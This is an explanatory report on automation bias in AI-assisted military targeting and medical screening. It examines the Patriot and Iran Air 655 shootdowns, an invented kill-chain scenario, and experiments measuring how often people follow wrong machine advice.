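# Automation bias in AI-generated target lists: how reviewers come to accept machine recommendations, and what reported cases reveal about error rates

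## How targets are approved and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking it oneself. Psychologists working with NASA studied it in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since found it in medicine and other fields where people decide whether to follow a computer's recommendation. Several militaries now use decision-support systems to help choose which people, buildings and vehicles to attack. This software gathers data and recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person.

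The main attraction of using AI to identify targets is speed. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. Twenty people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the system to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. A human still approves the target, but this is a safeguard only if the reviewer would notice a wrong recommendation, which depends a good deal on what they see and how long they have to look at it.

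### From sensor data to strike

American targeting doctrine is public, so its steps are a useful guide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and may be considered for attack by a commander. Targeting has six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff develop and prioritise possible targets, then work out which weapons or other means would suit each one. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result.

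Most of the checking happens before the commander's decision. *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*, the Field Artillery Association's adaptation of the official method, lists the steps as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation. Nomination means proposing a person, building or site as a target. Vetting means checking that the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate and current. Validation means checking that the target is lawful and fits the commander's aims and rules.

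*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by the conflict monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, describes an invented case in which a foreign military is watching a town from which its enemy has launched attacks. The story doesn't copy any state's actual procedure, so its events match the American steps only roughly.

Algorithms scan satellite images for changes and in one month flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The military draws an electronic boundary around the building, and software logs every phone that crosses it, dozens a day. The analyst on shift receives an alert about one phone. Software then intercepts and translates a text from that phone, and the words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst can see the original message but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator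 is away. Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo.

Software handles the next step, which amounts to a nomination. A scoring system uses call records, social media connections and facial recognition data to rate from 1 to 10 how likely a resident is to belong to the opposing army. Christo gets a seven, and the system classifies everyone at seven or above as a member. In a slower process like the one the Field Artillery Association describes, staff would open a folder on him and develop the case further before he became a candidate.

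The next step is vetting, in which agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency take part. American staff work from an electronic target folder, which holds the evidence and its sources. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* gives the example of a folder that has to show that a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store. The manual it discusses, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), also includes a time frame for "expedited" vetting. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) notes that the manual warns in bold type that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

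Christo's analyst has three minutes. The screen lists the evidence behind the score: two Facebook posts that software classified as possibly endorsing the opposing army, six calls to its members in two weeks, three sightings near one of its bases, and the share of his online contacts who belong to it (about 20% on Instagram and 30% on Facebook). The analyst scrolls through machine-translated captions, skips the rest and confirms the rating. More time would have helped only to a limited extent, because a soldier's brother, or a man who delivers bread to the base, could produce the same calls and sightings. Nearly everything on the screen also came from the software that produced the score, so reading it is a weak check on the score.

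Validation would normally involve a lawyer. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 doctrine, the staff judge advocate, who is the commander's legal adviser, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the commander may delegate both validation and approval of the target list. In the story, command receives a system-generated intelligence report, which is a summary of a summary, and quickly signs off on sending a drone. A lawyer can say whether it is lawful to attack a fighter who is loading weapons, but relies on the file to establish whether Christo is a fighter.

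How long this takes depends on the type of targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance and can schedule. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. Christo is a dynamic target. The drone's software picks out two more trucks, labels the objects going into them as large boxes or crates, and classifies four people as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The analyst urgently recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

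Combat assessment follows a strike. If the drone records three burning trucks, the footage confirms that the weapon hit what the crew aimed at, but not whether the crates held rockets or food, or whether Christo was a fighter. To answer those questions, someone must establish the ground truth, meaning what the person or object really was, independently of the system. If Christo was not a fighter but assessors count him as one because the system did, they record a mistake as a success.

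### Automation bias and its neighbours

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. An analyst who skips a check they could have made also shows this bias. Following the software is not always biased, though, since an analyst with no better information may be quite sensible to accept the answer of a system that is nearly always right.

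Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation, as when the analyst wrongly confirms Christo as a fighter. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the machine gave no alert. In targeting, an omission error might let an enemy unit escape, but it can also kill civilians. If the community centre has reopened as a clinic and the database has no record of it, no warning will appear, and a reviewer who relies on warnings will not check.

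Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means watching a machine less carefully because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A medical paper, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable and they are at the end of a shift. Roughly, complacency is about how someone monitors a machine and automation bias is about what they decide, but researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), a review of 35 studies.

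Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. A remedy for one error can cause the other, since a reviewer who learns to distrust all output will also reject correct warnings.

Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and remembering evidence for what one already believes, can look like automation bias. It starts from the reviewer's own opinion, whereas automation bias starts from the machine's output. The two can work together. Once the analyst suspects that Christo is a fighter because of his score, an ambiguous post starts to look like support for the enemy. But Romeo and Conti note that confirmation bias also leads people to rely too little on a system whose output contradicts their beliefs.

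The other is obedience to a procedure. Suppose standing orders tell staff to treat every score of seven or above as confirmed. An analyst who follows them may still know that the software makes mistakes. Kahn and colleagues attribute over-reliance to human error unless operating procedures instruct people to carry out recommendations without critical thought. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers organisations as a source of automation bias alongside individual users and technical design.

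We can separate the cases by imagining that Christo's score changes from seven to two while the evidence in his file stays the same. If the analyst's verdict changes too, even though the file plainly supports one answer, that is automation bias. An analyst who had already decided on "fighter" and reads everything in that light will keep the same verdict, which is confirmation bias. If the analyst doubts the score but signs because the orders require it, the fault is in the orders, and retraining the analyst would do little good. It is often impossible to tell from a news report of a bad strike which of these happened.

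### Why people stop checking

In 1996 work quoted by Horowitz and Kahn, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automated output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the machine's answer as a mental shortcut.

The best-known demonstration of automation bias is an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

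On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On the six wrong instructions, students with the aid followed 3.92 on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Students without the aid received no such instructions and could not make this mistake, so the second figure has no unaided comparison. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an article in the trade magazine Aviation Today, treated the results as an alarm about modern cockpits. That is fair, but the aided group also did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84.

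Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, offer several explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey point to attention, since people neglect the automated part of a job to spend their effort elsewhere. Skitka's students, for example, had a continuous joystick task. Divided attention cannot fully explain the bias, though. In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera reviewed the research and found the bias in single tasks as well, typically diagnostic ones where the answer was hard to verify. Reading a target folder seems closer to diagnosis than to watching a gauge, so relieving analysts of their other tasks would probably not solve the problem.

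People also treat the machine as an authority, and Skitka's data suggest they do so even when they expect it to make mistakes. The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its bad instructions. Knowing in general that a system makes mistakes seems to be quite different from suspecting the particular answer on the screen.

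Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The 39 participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have been explaining away a poor performance. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews and found that adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group. If people who approve targets do the same, a file with five signatures may have had fewer than five real reviews.

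Finally, checking takes effort. Romeo and Conti connect automation bias with the "cognitive miser" hypothesis that people avoid mental work where they can. In Skitka's experiment, the correct reading was on the same screen as the aid's message, so participants could have checked the message at a glance. Christo's analyst would have needed a translator and perhaps a week of surveillance to check.

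Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, report that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation that varied between high and low accuracy. This is probably because people learn from the results of their checks. A reviewer who checks fifty recommendations and finds them all correct trusts the system more and starts to feel that checking is a waste of time. If the system is sometimes less accurate, the reviewer has a reason to keep checking and gets some practice at recognising mistakes.

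Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison does not quite support this, because the two kinds of automation differed in steadiness as well as accuracy. Even if the inference is right, more accurate software can still lead to fewer wrong decisions. If one system makes 2 errors in 100 and its reviewers let 80% of them through, 1.6 wrong decisions result. If another makes 20 errors in 100 and its reviewers let 30% through, 6 result. Human review adds less to the first system, however, because it catches only 20% of the errors, compared with 70% in the second. Lyell and Coiera caution that the literature is fragmented and that few studies tested the effect statistically against a control group.

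### Four ways to count errors

A target list can score very well on one measure of accuracy and very badly on another. In an invented example, software examines 10,000 men in a town, 100 of whom are fighters.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fighter | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Civilian | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The base rate is the share of people examined who are real targets, in this example 1% (100 of 10,000). Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the system flags, 90% (90 of 100). The false positive rate is the share of people who are not targets that the system flags, 5% (495 of 9,900). Precision is the share of flagged people who are real targets, about 15% (90 of 585).

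The software classifies 95% of the men correctly, but about 85% of the men on its list are civilians. This happens because civilians outnumber fighters so heavily that 5% of the civilians is a much larger group than 90% of the fighters. In a town of the same size with 2,000 fighters instead of 100, software with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have a precision of about 82%. A reviewer who learned to trust the software in the second town could also trust it in the first, where most of the men it lists are civilians.

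Breast screening data show the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports interim results from a Swedish trial in which radiologists read mammograms with AI support. They recalled 2.2% of the women for further tests and found cancer in 6.1 per 1,000. So only a little over a quarter of the recalled women had cancer, even though the false positive rate was just 1.5%. Doctors can accept these false positives because a recall leads to another test.

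In the invented town, the reviewer is supposed to be the other test. To raise the list's precision from 15% to 90% without losing any fighters, reviewers would have to reject 485 of its 495 civilians. They could not add the 10 fighters the software missed, because they see only the names on the list.

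## Two air-defence shootdowns: trusting the machine too much and too little

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries had to pick out a few enemy missiles among many friendly aircraft, so the base rate was even lower than in the invented town. A Patriot battery is a ground-based unit that uses radar and software to track and classify objects in the air, and can shoot them down with missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, and only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine, and the Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

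Nine of those eleven engagements were against real missiles, a precision of about 82%. The two mistakes come to about 0.005% of friendly sorties. Both figures count only the times a battery fired, so they are error rates for the software and its operators together. They leave out any case in which the software wrongly flagged an aircraft and the crew held fire. The Board published no count of such false alarms, and its full report is secret. It noted that with about 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could end in a shootdown.

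### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

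The crew did check the classification, using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a military aircraft's transponder answers a coded radio signal. The battery sent the signal and got no answer because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the pilot and navigator did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. But the software already used the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew were partly checking the classification against evidence it was already based on, much as Christo's analyst did.

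Asking someone else would have been a better check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. They could also have waited. The British board of inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

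The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. The software's criteria were also generic. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement also allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

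US Central Command also found that the crew had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the transponder, which was only one of eight contributory factors on the British list. The shootdown was a commission error, but it is hard to blame it mainly on the crew's judgement, because they did what the Army had taught them to do and much of the over-reliance came from that training.

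### The F/A-18

The second shootdown happened after commanders had become more cautious. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, explains that a Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado was shot down, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before firing.

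On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor's seeker looked for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, as The Register (2004) reported.

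The Defense Science Board describes the event a little differently, saying that the system classified a coalition aircraft as a ballistic missile. If Hawley is right, the crew never had a reading of the jet to judge. The director could have checked which mode the batteries were in, but he either did not know or forgot. Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight. He does not say how long the director had, but he notes that ballistic missile engagements often leave too little time to ask a higher authority for permission.

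The standby rule came from distrust of the machine, and it failed because the step that was supposed to give people a second look also released the missile. Adding a human step does little good if the person taking it does not know what it will trigger.

Hawley traces both accidents to decisions made long before the war. The engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no airliners or friendly jets to misidentify. The Army's guidance when it fielded the Patriot in 1984 was not to use that mode. Patriot crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to trust it. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

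Hawley's account presents him as having been right, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the system. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but not a sky in which friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful, because he thinks people are very poor at watching a nearly autonomous system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment.

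Hawley does not want crews to distrust the system in every situation, either. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took the Patriot out of combat, and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came.

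### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers, displays and weapons control. Citing CSET's 2024 report, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias.

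The US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support the first half of that claim. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was a matter for human judgement. One operator labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast, and another later tagged it as an F-14 fighter on the large screens, so the mistaken identification shown there came from the crew.

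Aegis did measure the aircraft's flight correctly. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet and sending only a Mode III transponder code, the kind airliners use. The code was weak evidence, because military aircraft can send Mode III codes too. The altitude was better evidence, but it appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. The large screens the captain relied on could not show it in real time.

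The F-14 label came from a misread instrument. The identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators concluded that he had left his interrogation device set to the area around Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The device had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew's first big mistake was to believe a machine's reading and attach it to the wrong aircraft, which does not fit algorithm aversion well.

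Reports followed that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The tactical information coordinator repeated them over the internal radio circuit, although his own console would have shown a climb. The senior air-warfare officer had the same information on his console but passed the reports on without looking at it. He said later that he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues. The captain, Will Rogers, was busy with a gun battle against Iranian boats. He decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. An officer had suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge him.

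Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator had become convinced he was watching an F-14 and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit, a process they called "scenario fulfillment". This is close to confirmation bias. The crew's memories were also unreliable. The air control supervisor clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the recordings show that the aircraft reached that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, while falling.

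The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation for the reported descent. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474, which the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet. He was correctly told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, but this described the Navy jet. The inquiry ruled out a related mix-up, in which one number stands for two aircraft. However, its timeline shows an operator briefly selecting a track 4474 about two minutes before the missiles hit. That track was some 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. If *The Fog of War* is right, the software's renumbering contributed to the mistake. The recordings cannot settle this because they did not capture what Rogers and his senior officers called up on their own consoles.

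The best evidence for Kahn and colleagues' view is an opinion in the inquiry that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's data. The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the data would have mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably was not, because the aircraft would still have been unidentified, approaching the ship and not answering warnings. Both men defended the decision to fire, and the military was investigating itself, so their views of Rogers deserve some caution. The recorded climb is much harder to dispute. It would have removed a strong sign of an attack, though it would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner. The crew can fairly be said to have made too little use of the system, but it never gave them a correct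 identification to overrule.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner from its steady climb and the absence of a fighter's electronic emissions. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

### Why "trust the machine less" is not enough

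Advice to trust the machine less might have led the Patriot crew to wait a few seconds and spare the Tornado. On the Vincennes it would have been useless or worse, because the officer who needed to look at his console was already relying on other people. Advice to trust the machine more would also have failed, since it would have encouraged the Patriot crew to fire.

A more specific rule would be to treat a label as a guess and check it against measurements such as altitude and speed. This could well have helped on the Vincennes. It would have helped less with the Tornado, whose flight path matched the software's description of a missile, and not at all with the F/A-18, because the track was false. In those two cases, the crews would have needed information from outside the system.

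CSET compares the Patriot and Aegis in a case study and mainly concludes that two organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and procedures can build in automation bias. It adds that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, but mishaps remain possible. *Machine Failing* (2024), which includes the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns among its cases, examines earlier causes in how militaries buy and develop software. Design clearly mattered in both shootdowns, given the Patriot's broad missile criteria and the missing altitude on the large Aegis screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that, after the Vincennes inquiry, the Pentagon planned to modify those displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Showing the altitude on the large screens would help a captain however much he trusted the computer.

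Unlike someone reviewing a target list, these crews also thought they were about to be attacked. If the object had been a missile or a fighter jet, waiting for better information could have killed them. A person on a list prepared in advance usually poses no immediate danger to the reviewer, who can ask for more evidence. Delay is still risky, since a real combatant may escape and kill someone later. But if the reviewer has only a minute, that is usually because commanders have set that pace. Urgent strikes like the one on Christo's convoy fall somewhere in between.

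A list can also repeat the same error many times. The Patriot's broad criteria led a crew to fire on one aircraft whose flight profile matched them. Similarly broad criteria, applied to a database of a city's residents, could produce hundreds of wrong names in an afternoon, and a reviewer who sees the names one at a time may not notice the pattern.

Mistakes on a target list are also harder to discover. An air force notices when its own jet does not return, and the American commander in the Gulf soon learned that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. Investigators had wreckage and a data recorder from the Tornado, and second-by-second recordings from the Vincennes. When an army kills a man it wrongly listed as a fighter, nobody on its own side is missing to prompt an inquiry.

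## Experiments on people given wrong machine advice

Researchers running an experiment know which recommendations are wrong, because they chose or invented them. They can therefore measure how often people catch a mistake, which an army reviewing its own strikes can seldom do. The results range from wrong advice doing almost no harm to experts misjudging most of the cases where they received it.

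### Simulated targeting decisions

In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues had 100 adults aged 18 to 28 run a simplified command post. A map showed three enemy units, several friendly ones and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the artillery unit that should engage it, following fixed rules about distance. In some trials, software recommended a pairing, and participants could click a button to see the distances behind it.

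Each participant did 50 trials unaided, then 50 with recommendations that were always right, then 200 with recommendations that were right 80% of the time. The researchers told them the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. Average accuracy was about 83% unaided, 94% with the perfect aid and 89% with the imperfect one, so even the imperfect aid helped overall.

The paper was mainly about genetics. The researchers picked participants from 795 people to form two groups of 50 with opposite variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. On the 40 trials with wrong advice, one group got 75.4% right and the other 86.5%. Both groups got about 91% right when the advice was correct.

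Almost nobody pressed the information button while the aid was perfect. With the imperfect aid, both groups checked little when the recommendation was right, but when the recommendation was wrong, the more accurate group checked more than twice as often as the other. Participants did not know in advance which recommendations were wrong, so they had presumably noticed something odd on the map first, whereas a target file may contain nothing that makes a wrong name stand out.

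The harm looks smaller compared with unaided performance. The weaker group's 75.4% was about 7 points below its unaided score, and the stronger group's 86.5% was slightly above its own. But everyone did the conditions in the same order, so practice may have hidden some of the harm. The main weakness is the sample, since people from two genetic extremes don't represent the general population. Parasuraman and colleagues called for others to replicate the result, preferably with more people.

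Participants in a later pair of experiments had much worse advice and no way to check it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students and then 423 American adults online. Each person flew 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission, they saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, with no gap between them. Four pictures carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. They could look at it for as long as they liked, but the building itself gave no clue.

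A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, with equal probability, so its advice was right about half the time. It had been introduced as able to process such images but fallible. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online group 67.3%. Accuracy on those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected by chance, in the online group.

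The study is known for these drops of about 20 percentage points, but they apply only to trials where the robot disagreed. People almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, so the drop over all 12 trials was probably closer to 9 points for the students and 12 for the online group.

"Overtrust" describes this outcome better than the participants' reasoning. On average, they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Switching to the robot's answer is fairly sensible for someone who believes that. The number of disagreements also gave them little warning. A person who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time on about four missions in 12, and these participants saw six disagreements.

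Participants were less willing to reverse a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one. Holbrook and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Changing "civilian" to "enemy" meant preparing to fire on people they had just judged innocent. The instructions said that sparing enemies would also cost civilian lives, but participants seem to have treated holding fire as the safer mistake.

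The researchers suggest that people may therefore resist wrong advice to attack more than wrong advice to hold back. That resistance may be weaker when people review target lists. The participants had decided that the building was civilian before the robot contradicted them, whereas someone reviewing a nomination sees the word "enemy" first and may never form the opposite view.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their decisions 67.9% of the time with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1% with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to targeting software, which usually has no humanlike appearance. The study's main weakness is that it gave untrained people a memory test, which Holbrook and colleagues say bears no resemblance to real military threat detection.

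People with military training can be swayed too. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had done three months of command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for both kinds of adviser. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes are evidence of influence, not of error. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

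Sánchez describes an experiment that fits the similar effect of robot and human advisers. Doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent with either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be how uncertain people treat advice from any source.

### Radiologists reading scans

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually controlled by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

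| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group and reports that the very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the job. Because there were only five of them, the 45.5% is a rough figure.

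The main weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, which the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate anyway. The correct suggestions probably also raised the scores in the middle column, so the gap between the columns reflects both the harm of bad advice and the help of good advice. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

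Newer studies include the missing comparison. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan ran the closest to a replication, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, first unaided and later with AI suggestions, 30% of which the team had shifted by one category. Readers who saw a wrong suggestion before deciding followed it in 36.1% of cases. Deciding first helped little, since readers who saw the wrong suggestion only after making their own reading still changed from a correct rating to the wrong one in 33.9% of cases. The least experienced readers followed wrong advice 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%, though each of these groups had only two people.

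A second study found harm from missing alerts but not from false ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 cases with and without a commercial AI tool. On cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. These misses were omission errors, and eye-tracking showed that the readers looked at such cases slightly less.

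Among healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The tool displayed a suspicion score with each prompt, and a low score may have reassured them. In one published example, false prompts scored 35% or less, and the number of readers who wrongly marked the case fell from six to two. A target reviewer who sees only the word "member" gets no such indication of uncertainty.

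*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) also found that some experts resist false alarms. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, in 20 brain scans, and the software raised a false alarm on half of the scans. Inexperienced radiologists rated 63.3% of the falsely flagged spots as certainly normal without the software, but only 23.3% with it. The very experienced radiologists rated 63.3% as certainly normal both times. Each group had only three radiologists, so this doesn't overturn Dratsch's finding about experts, but it suggests that experts' resistance depends on the task.

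### Errors that outlast the advice

A machine's advice can keep influencing people after it is taken away. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images made up of dark and light cells. The disease was present if one colour was in the majority and absent if the other was. In the first experiment, 85 of 169 psychology students also saw a label from a supposed AI. The label was right on 50 images and wrong on 10, and all ten errors were on the same kind of image, with a 40/60 split between the colours.

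Students without the label misclassified 0.69 of those ten images on average, and students with it misclassified 2.21. The scores varied widely, which suggests that some people followed most of the wrong labels and many followed few or none.

Two online experiments, with 199 and 197 people, then removed the labels partway through. In the first, people with labels got 35% of the misleading images wrong, and still got 18% wrong after the labels were removed. The comparison group, which never had labels, got only 5% wrong in that later phase. In the second, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33%. Participants also tended to carry the machine's mistake over to new images with an even split, for which the rule gave no answer.

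About 81% of people in the last experiment noticed that the machine made mistakes, but noticing was not enough to stop people from repeating them. Practice did not help either. People who began unaided misclassified 7% of the kind of image that the machine mislabelled, but 37% once its labels appeared. Vicente and Matute think participants may have learned a new rule from the machine's output.

The study's main weakness is its artificial task. The disease was fictitious and the participants were not clinicians. The unaided phase came straight after the aided one, so it is unknown whether the effect would last a week. The task was also so easy that an aid could hardly improve on unaided performance, so the study could detect harm but little benefit.

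A study in real clinics offers a weak parallel. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in patients could explain the fall. The parallel is also weak because the fall suggests a loss of vigilance, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants copied a specific mistake.

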